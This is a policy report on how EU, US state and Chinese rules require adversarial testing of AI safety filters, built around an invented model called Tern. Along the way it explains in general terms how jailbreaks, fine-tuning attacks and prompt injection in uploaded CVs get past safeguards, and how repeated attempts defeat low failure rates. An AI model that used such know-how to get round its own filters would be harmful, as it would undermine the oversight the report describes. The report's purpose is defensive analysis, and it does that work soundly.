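Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on a small set of examples so that it stops refusing requests. "Sufficiently" means the filter need not be perfect. The standard also depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers can reach Tern only through the company's servers, every request has to pass through the filter. If the company lets people download Tern, they can run it without the filter, which is a separate program. The company could then not rely on the filter to make the risk acceptable, however well it had performed in tests.

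Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards themselves, and it ties the effort to what is at stake. The more the decision to release depends on a particular safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests of that safeguard must be. A company whose model couldn't help with weapons anyway could test its filter lightly, but Tern's developer has to test its filter thoroughly. The company must use state-of-the-art techniques and consider three things:

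- Does the filter work as planned? It may block dangerous requests in English but let the same requests through in Hungarian or in a photograph of a handwritten note.
- Has anyone circumvented it? The company must consider the jailbreaks that its own testers find as well as any that outsiders have already used.
- How likely is it that the filter will become less effective as attackers invent new techniques?

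The company must attack the filter with at least state-of-the-art techniques, even though the graduate in Tern's first scenario may know only the jailbreaks that people post on forums. This makes sense because skilled attackers can publish what they find, and the graduate then needs only to copy it. The automated search for "universal" jailbreaks that AISI introduced in February 2026 is the sort of technique that such a company would now find hard to ignore.

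The company should keep the results of the two kinds of test separate. Tests without the filter show how much Tern could help an attacker who got past it, while tests with the filter show how hard it is to get past. A company that tested only the filtered version might see only refusals and wrongly conclude that Tern had learned little about weapons. The code requires the report to the AI Office to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability.

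### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires the testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so Tern's testers should include people who understand biological weapons as well as people who know how to break filters. The code suggests qualifications such as a doctorate, relevant publications or three years' work in the field.

Testers must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that tries to answer every request. Testers also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support. Without these, a software bug that crashes the model halfway through a task could look like a lack of ability.

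Testers must also have enough time. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A new or difficult method may take longer. Even so, the example makes it harder for a company to leave testing until just before a launch.

Staff and time limit what a test can prove. Five people who work eight hours a day for 20 days can spend 800 hours attacking Tern's filter. Two people on the same schedule can spend only 320. If the company wants to claim that the filter would withstand 600 hours of skilled attack, two testers can't show this in 20 days, even if they never get through.

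The company's own staff may do much of this work, although Appendix 3.5 generally requires independent outside evaluators too.

### Deciding whether to release

Once it has the results, the company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to apply the criteria in its framework with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that people find ways to circumvent or switch off the safeguards.

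Suppose that under the company's framework, the risk is acceptable if a skilled attacker would need more than 300 hours to reliably get weapons advice through the filter. The company's testers do so in 340 hours. Tern would pass without a safety margin, but real attackers may be luckier or more inventive than the testers, so the company has added a margin of 300 hours. Tern fails because its filter needed to withstand 600 hours in the test.

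The code contains no such figures. It requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk, and the company must justify the one it chose. If the company had chosen a margin of 30 hours instead, it could have released Tern on the same test results. The AI Office could question such a thin margin, but it would have to argue that the margin was not appropriate for the risk.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, it must take steps such as restricting or postponing the release, or recalling a model already on the market. It must also add safeguards as necessary and repeat the assessment.

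Tern's developer postpones the launch. It retrains the filter on the jailbreaks its testers found and limits detailed answers about dangerous microbes to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Five testers then spend 800 hours attacking the improved version without finding a reliable jailbreak. The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases Tern.

Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release. Keeping an unsafe model in-house may not be enough to comply, since the company's own staff could misuse the model or someone could steal it. But a model that only a few trusted engineers can reach poses much less risk, so Tern's developer could reasonably decide it was safe to keep working on the filter.

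The company decides whether to release the model, and the code doesn't require it to wait for the AI Office's approval. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

The report also fulfils much of the duty to document adversarial testing. It must describe how the company conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Random sampling prevents the company from showing only the conversations in which its filter did well. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Tern, one obvious condition is that someone publishes a reliable way past the filter.

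### After release

If the jailbreak is published two months after the launch, the company should have a good chance of noticing, because the code requires it to monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include watching public forums and paying outsiders who report weaknesses (a bug bounty). The jailbreak undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, so the company must update its report within a reasonable time and repeat the full assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must act under Measure 4.2, for example by suspending Tern's answers on certain topics until it has repaired the filter.

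The jailbreak isn't necessarily a "serious incident" that the company has to report. The code's deadlines depend on the harm that a model has helped to cause:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

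The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If someone used the jailbreak in an attack that killed a person, the company would have ten days to send its first report. Its final report would have to analyse the causes, including any circumvention of its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to delay reporting for as long as possible.

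The code treats cybersecurity mainly as protection against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A signatory has to protect its model against, among others, outside criminals with resources comparable to about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to a million euros. It should also red-team its own networks and buildings, which is separate from red-teaming the model. Recital 115 treats circumvention of safety measures as a cybersecurity issue, but the code covers jailbreaks mostly under safety mitigations.

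A signatory need not follow the code's cybersecurity commitment for a model less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. There is no matching exemption from the duty to make safeguards robust against jailbreaks.

### What following the code proves

Providers don't have to sign the code. Article 55(2), as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, lets them use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that comply with such a standard would be presumed to meet the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

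The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A signatory therefore has a good idea of what the regulator will look at, whereas a provider that chooses its own methods has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough.

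But according to the code's own statement of objectives, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The European Union confirmed this in 2026 in a recital of the amending law, which says that the codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve the codes by a binding act and instead requires it to publish its assessment of their adequacy.

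If Tern's developer carries out every step in good faith, it will have strong evidence that it complied with Article 55. The Commission could still find a breach, for example if the developer had set its tiers so high that no model would ever reach them. A company that departs from the code hasn't necessarily broken the law. For example, it might give its testers only 12 days but let them use a much faster automated method, then try to show that the results were at least as reliable.

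The code may influence companies that don't sign it. They have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission will probably compare them with the code's detailed methods, which it has already endorsed.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reports that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach".

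The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies test their models in the way the code describes, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk, and many of the listed firms are small. According to the European Commission, providers that neither have such a model nor intend to develop one can choose whether to sign that chapter. Several small firms on an April 2026 copy of the list were no longer on it by September, but the large American developers were on both versions.

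Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Meta had called the code too restrictive. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026. These companies must still comply with Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. By not signing, they give up the greater legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters pointed out in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

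In September 2026, the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 version of the code and mentioned no revision. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The code requires state-of-the-art techniques, so its requirements will rise as testing methods improve, even if the text stays the same. A company that tested Tern's successor in 2027 using only 2025 techniques would probably fall short of them.

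## What do American state laws on frontier models require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the three laws requires red-teaming or a specific level of resistance to jailbreaks. A developer has to attack its own model only if its framework says it will. Two earlier attempts to impose a more direct duty, one federal and one Californian, failed.

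### Two abandoned attempts

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The general threshold was 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure. Companies had to report how they protected their model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also had to report the results of their red-team tests, but the order set no standard that models had to pass. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

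California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It would have required developers of models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train to take "reasonable care" against critical harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer whose weapons filter failed against a jailbreak that people were already sharing on forums would have struggled to show reasonable care, regardless of what it had promised in its published plan.

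Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

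### Who the laws cover

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

Tern, the invented model from the previous section, took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so Article 55 of the AI Act covers it and the state laws do not. Suppose its developer trains a successor, Tern 2, using 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 in a later stage that rewards good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Tern 2 is a frontier model under those state laws.

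Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of 400 million dollars could train a model as capable as Tern 2 without having to publish a safety framework. The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

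### What the safety framework must contain

Under each law, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics. These bear most directly on testing and hardening:

- how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies mitigations in response to those assessments
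- how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
- how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by outsiders or by its own staff

The other topics include technical standards, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

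"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

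A jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of Tern 2 could clearly create such a risk. One that helps a criminal break into a power company's computers may not, even if the damage exceeds a billion dollars, because the model has not acted without human oversight if the criminal directs the attack step by step. The European code's category of large-scale cyberattacks does not require the model to act without human oversight.

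The laws also exclude risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore ignore a jailbreak that only produces textbook chemistry, but it cannot excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot also gives it.

### What developers must publish and report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report contains mostly details unrelated to safety, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. Letting an outside team evaluate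 an unreleased model does not count as release, so a developer can bring in red-teamers before it publishes the report.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redaction is sensible, since a full account of how testers got past a weapons filter would help attackers. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

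Developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which are defined narrowly. An incident qualifies if unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The only kind that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

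If someone publishes a jailbreak that reliably gets past Tern 2's filter, none of the three states requires the developer to report it. Even an attack that used the jailbreak and injured ten people might not have to be reported, because the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk is more than 50 victims. The European code can require a report after a single death.

The three laws differ mainly in their dates and deadlines:

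| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Release and incident reports required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" the ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
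| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The New York column follows the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which delays the framework requirement until 2028 but gives no starting date for release and incident reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027. So for a year, Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it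 does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because large developers covered by California's law already need a framework.

New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, so it adds no testing requirement. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

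### Does any of the laws require red-teaming?

The three laws require some kind of assessment, but the duties they impose do not mention red-teaming, adversarial testing or jailbreaks. Each law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that ruled out any assessment would probably not qualify. The developer must then carry out what its framework says.

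But the laws let the developer choose the method, the effort and the pass mark. A developer could give the model a written biology exam, train it to refuse questions about weapons, and never ask anyone to try to get past the refusals. On its face, the text only requires the developer to describe how it approaches reviewing "the adequacy of mitigations". A court might still be persuaded by the fair engineering point that a developer cannot review their adequacy without attacking them.

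The framework must likewise describe how the developer secures its model weights, but no state law specifies how capable a thief those practices must stop. The European code, by contrast, describes the attackers that a signatory must withstand.

### A plan that promises little

This approach penalises broken promises, so it can treat a careful developer worse than a careless one. Suppose Tern 2's developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack the model's weapons filter for at least 400 hours before release. A rival promises only to test safeguards "by methods the company considers suitable". Both companies pay experts for 300 hours of attacks, find no reliable jailbreak, and release their models. Tern 2's developer has broken the law because it did not follow its own framework, while the rival has complied and might still have complied after only three hours of testing.

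A cautious company may therefore keep its real testing programme in an internal document and publish something vaguer. New York's law makes that harder because the published framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its mitigations, so a phrase like "suitable methods" is unlikely to be enough. But a developer can still describe a weak test in detail. The New York office that administers the law may adopt rules to implement it and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could probably ask for more information about tests, but the law doesn't clearly let it decide which tests a developer must run.

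Other provisions limit how much a developer can rely on a vague plan. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had never attacked its own filter could not safely claim that the filter withstands skilled attackers. Developers must also summarise their assessments at each release, so journalists and customers may notice if these are thin. Their frameworks must also explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which would be awkward for a company that did no red-teaming while its competitors did.

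A developer can also weaken its commitments. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the laws don't require the justification to be good. Read literally, they would let Tern 2's developer cut the 400 hours to 100, release the model the next day and publish the new framework three weeks later. The transparency report due at release would still have to summarise what the company did to fulfil its framework, which might reveal the change sooner.

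The laws could have more effect on developers that have signed the safety chapter of the European code. If such a company publishes the same testing commitments in California, the state's attorney general can enforce them.

### What New York removed

The New York legislature first passed a stronger law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the June 2025 version, which applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, these developers had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". They could not release the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars of damage, through a weapon or through certain crimes committed by a model acting on its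 own.

That version did not mention red-teaming or jailbreaks either, and it set no numerical standard. It required the developer to describe in detail how it would test whether its model "could be misused", and to keep test records good enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Harm that another person inflicted could also count against the developer if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

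Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. The changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They replaced the original text with one close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several of New York's own provisions survived. These include the 72-hour deadline.

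Suppose Tern 2's developer promised very little in its framework and releases the model with a filter that people with little skill can bypass. Under the original act, the attorney general could have argued that the safeguards were not appropriate and that the release created an unreasonable risk, even if nobody had been harmed. Under the amended act, she has to find a broken promise, a misleading statement, or a missing or defective document.

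New York also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The original act required them to tell the state within 72 hours about a "critical failure" of technical controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak of a weapons filter could well have qualified. The amended definition excludes such a jailbreak unless a catastrophe follows.

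### Is disclosure enough?

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Frontier AI was advancing quickly, and legislators wanted to follow it without burdening smaller companies. They also argued that greater transparency would improve accountability and competition.

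The best argument for requiring disclosure rather than specific tests is that nobody yet knows which tests should be compulsory. A statute that prescribed the methods of 2025 would keep expert staff busy testing outdated attacks in 2027. If developers publish what they do, outsiders can compare them, competitors can copy good ideas, and legislators can later turn the best practices into rules. The laws also make developers' promises more binding. Before, a company under pressure to launch could skip a test it had announced and face little more than criticism.

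A disclosure duty also spares officials from deciding how much danger is too much. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the original act gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what an unreasonable risk was. Developers might not have learned which risks counted as unreasonable until the state took them to court. It is much easier to establish whether a company carried out the 400 hours of testing it promised.

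The main argument against disclosure is that it informs people who can do little with the information. The likely victims of an attack are mostly not the developer's customers, and they cannot use a redacted summary to avoid the harm. A disclosure duty also constrains the least careful developers least. SB 53's findings partly support this argument, stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But the law imposes no general duty to take that care, although it leaves existing duties under other laws intact.

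The argument from ignorance is also a weak reason to leave out a duty to test, though it is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests or a numerical pass mark into a statute. A state could require adversarial testing and let the developer choose the attacks, as Article 55 does. This would not settle how much testing is enough, but a developer that never attacked its model would be in breach, which it might not be now in any of the three states.

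### Could federal law override the state laws?

As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing the three state laws. Since 2025, the White House and many technology companies have sought pre-emption, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he called on Congress to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported, and accused many in Washington of being captive to an industry that wanted no regulation.

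In 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws it considers too burdensome, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

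None of these steps is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. It says the same of the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 sought comments on a proposed policy statement that state AI laws give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Lawsuits can still put pressure on states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

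In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill that matters most for the three state laws. It would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

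In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began to rework the bill. Her outline would pre-empt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive but California's 15-day deadline would not. It would be harder to judge whether a state duty to publish a detailed plan is less protective than a federal duty to undergo review. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

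## How can anyone tell whether a model is robust enough?

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15 and an "adequate" one in Article 55, and the code of practice calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust". A tester can't tell from these terms when to stop. Someone has to decide which attacks to test, how much effort to put into them and what result is good enough. The EU has given much of this work to standards bodies, whose drafts largely leave the provider to decide what result is good enough. China, by contrast, has written pass marks into a national standard.

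### How a standard fills in a vague word

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write technical standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. A committee drafts each standard, and the members then vote and comment on it in a public enquiry. The members normally hold a second, formal vote before publication.

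A published standard gains special legal effect only after the European Commission finds that it accurately reflects the Act and places a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements unless they can show otherwise, but only for requirements the standard covers.

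Without a standard, the firm that makes the CV-screening program must explain from scratch why comparing a file's text with the visible page is an "appropriate" defence against hidden instructions. If there were a standard, the firm could point to the relevant clause and show that it did what the clause requires, and a regulator who considered that too little would have to explain why. The firm could still ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way.

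The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a firm could comply with all of it and still sell a program that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

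### The draft standard on attacks

The standard meant to deal with the hidden line is prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) and takes a provider through six stages. For the CV program they would look roughly like this:

1. The firm describes the circumstances, such as who can upload CVs and which data and components need protection.
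2. It identifies the program's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
3. It determines which risks are relevant and whether it can accept them.
4. It selects measures. For each type of attack listed in Article 15(5), the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. Another clause covers threats to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.
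5. It tests the program. The draft covers poisoning, adversarial testing, attacks on confidentiality and red-teaming, as well as assumptions about how much the attacker knows and events that should trigger a new test.
6. It documents all of this.

The draft fills some gaps in Article 15. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act doesn't mention, so it clearly covers the hidden line in the CV. Its scope includes organisational as well as technical solutions, although the organisational controls it recommends appear only in a non-binding annex. It is less clear about who counts as an "unauthorised third party". The introduction repeats that phrase, but the definition of cybersecurity follows a recital in referring to "malicious third parties".

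prEN 18282 does not cover ordinary IT security, so a firm that followed it would probably still have to deal separately with tricks that would also fool a simple keyword counter.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But it also states that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it allows a provider to use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in its documentation. The clause on acceptance criteria for tests takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for pass marks suited to products as different as medical devices and exam-grading software.

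A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers acceptable risk. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The software firm might decide that hidden text may change the ranking for at most one manipulated CV in 1,000, while a competitor allows one in 50. Both could follow the procedure. The competitor would have to defend its figure, and an authority could find the defence weak, but the draft gives the authority no figure to compare it with.

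This is a sensible way to write one document for thousands of different products. But it means that assessors will spend much of their time judging the provider's reasoning, and that two firms with the same certificate may have products that differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

### A fast track with a price

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 started more than eight months late and ran from May to July 2026. That summer, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the draft's publication date. This would leave the Commission almost eleven months for its review before Article 15 begins to apply to hiring software. The reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about three months after that standard was announced, so the timetable is feasible if there are no further delays.

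To save time, CEN and CENELEC had decided that a draft approved by members in the enquiry needs no formal vote, and that the committee deals with members' comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an expert pointed out in July 2026 that a recommended defence no longer works, the first edition might therefore still recommend it. Work on the next version is supposed to start immediately after publication.

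Several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more here than it would for a purely technical standard, because the legislature left "appropriate" open. The people who write the standard will in practice decide much of what that word requires, and both job applicants and software firms have an interest in the result. Outside groups do have some access, since the committee includes 17 partner and liaison organisations, among them trade unions and equality bodies, which can comment on drafts (adamleonsmith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

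### A baseline from ETSI

ETSI, a third European standards body, already has a finished standard on AI security. It adopted EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), on 8 December 2025. The standard sets 13 principles for the life of an AI system, from design to disposal, and indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible for each. Principle 9 requires appropriate testing and evaluation. A separate ETSI document gives guidance on assessing whether a system meets the requirements.

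EN 304 223 covers AI models and systems whether or not they are high-risk, but is not meant for systems that academics build only for research. It creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission references it in the Official Journal. It could still serve as evidence, because ETSI calls its requirements a baseline, and a firm that had met none of them would find it hard to argue that it had kept up with good practice.

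### Two meanings of "state of the art"

Good practice matters because Article 8 measures high-risk systems against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft standard on risk management defines this as what people in the field now generally accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental.

The code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets a more demanding standard. It uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond accepted best practice. Article 55 can be read in this stricter sense because it refers to the state of the art without the words "generally acknowledged".

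Suppose researchers publish a new automated attack in March, and by June only three laboratories use it. The maker of the CV program can probably leave the attack out of its tests, since hardly anyone yet accepts it as normal practice. The developer of Tern, the invented model whose filter blocks advice on biological weapons, would need a good reason to leave it out. If most testing firms have adopted the attack a year later, the CV firm will need a good reason too.

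There is a case for treating high-risk systems differently from models like Tern. Thousands of firms make high-risk systems, and most cannot follow every new paper, while a few well-funded companies build models like Tern. Both definitions have weaknesses. A technique takes time to become generally acknowledged, but attackers can use it the day it appears. The forefront of research is harder to identify. Two competent experts may disagree about which of last month's papers belongs to it, so a developer cannot be sure that it has done enough.

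### China's pass marks

The developer would not face that uncertainty under China's approach. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks the standard as formally a recommendation, but regulators use its requirements when deciding whether a company may register a chatbot for public use.

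The provider must compile three banks of questions and test its service on random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

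The third bank is a clever addition because a chatbot that refused everything would fail it, despite getting a perfect score on the second.

The standard lists 31 risks, many of which have little to do with the catastrophes the European code addresses. They include breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, as well as discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. But a state could use the same method for questions about weapons. Its advantages are that a provider knows before the test what it has to achieve, an official can read the result without a theory of reasonable care, and services that take the same test can be compared.

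However, providers may not all use the same test, because each compiles its own question banks, subject to rules on size and coverage. One provider's 500 questions may be blunt while another's are tricky, and a provider can train its model on the questions later used to test it.

### Why a small failure rate can mislead

A service can pass by refusing 95% of forbidden questions, which means it can answer 15 of the 300 in the sample. How much this helps an attacker depends on how often the attacker can try.

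Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so one result reveals nothing about the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
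| 5% | 40% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 1,000 times. If the filter let through a tenth as many attempts, the same attacker would have about a one in ten chance of success, but could restore the original odds by making 10,000 attempts, which software can do overnight.

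How much this matters depends on the harm. A homework tutor that gives away one solution in 1,000 has hardly failed, but one full answer about a weapon might be enough to count as a failure. The developer can also reduce the number of attempts, n, instead of the chance that each one succeeds, p. If Tern's developer suspends an account after five blocked requests about weapons, an attacker needs 200 accounts to make 1,000 such requests. Testing only the filter would miss this protection.

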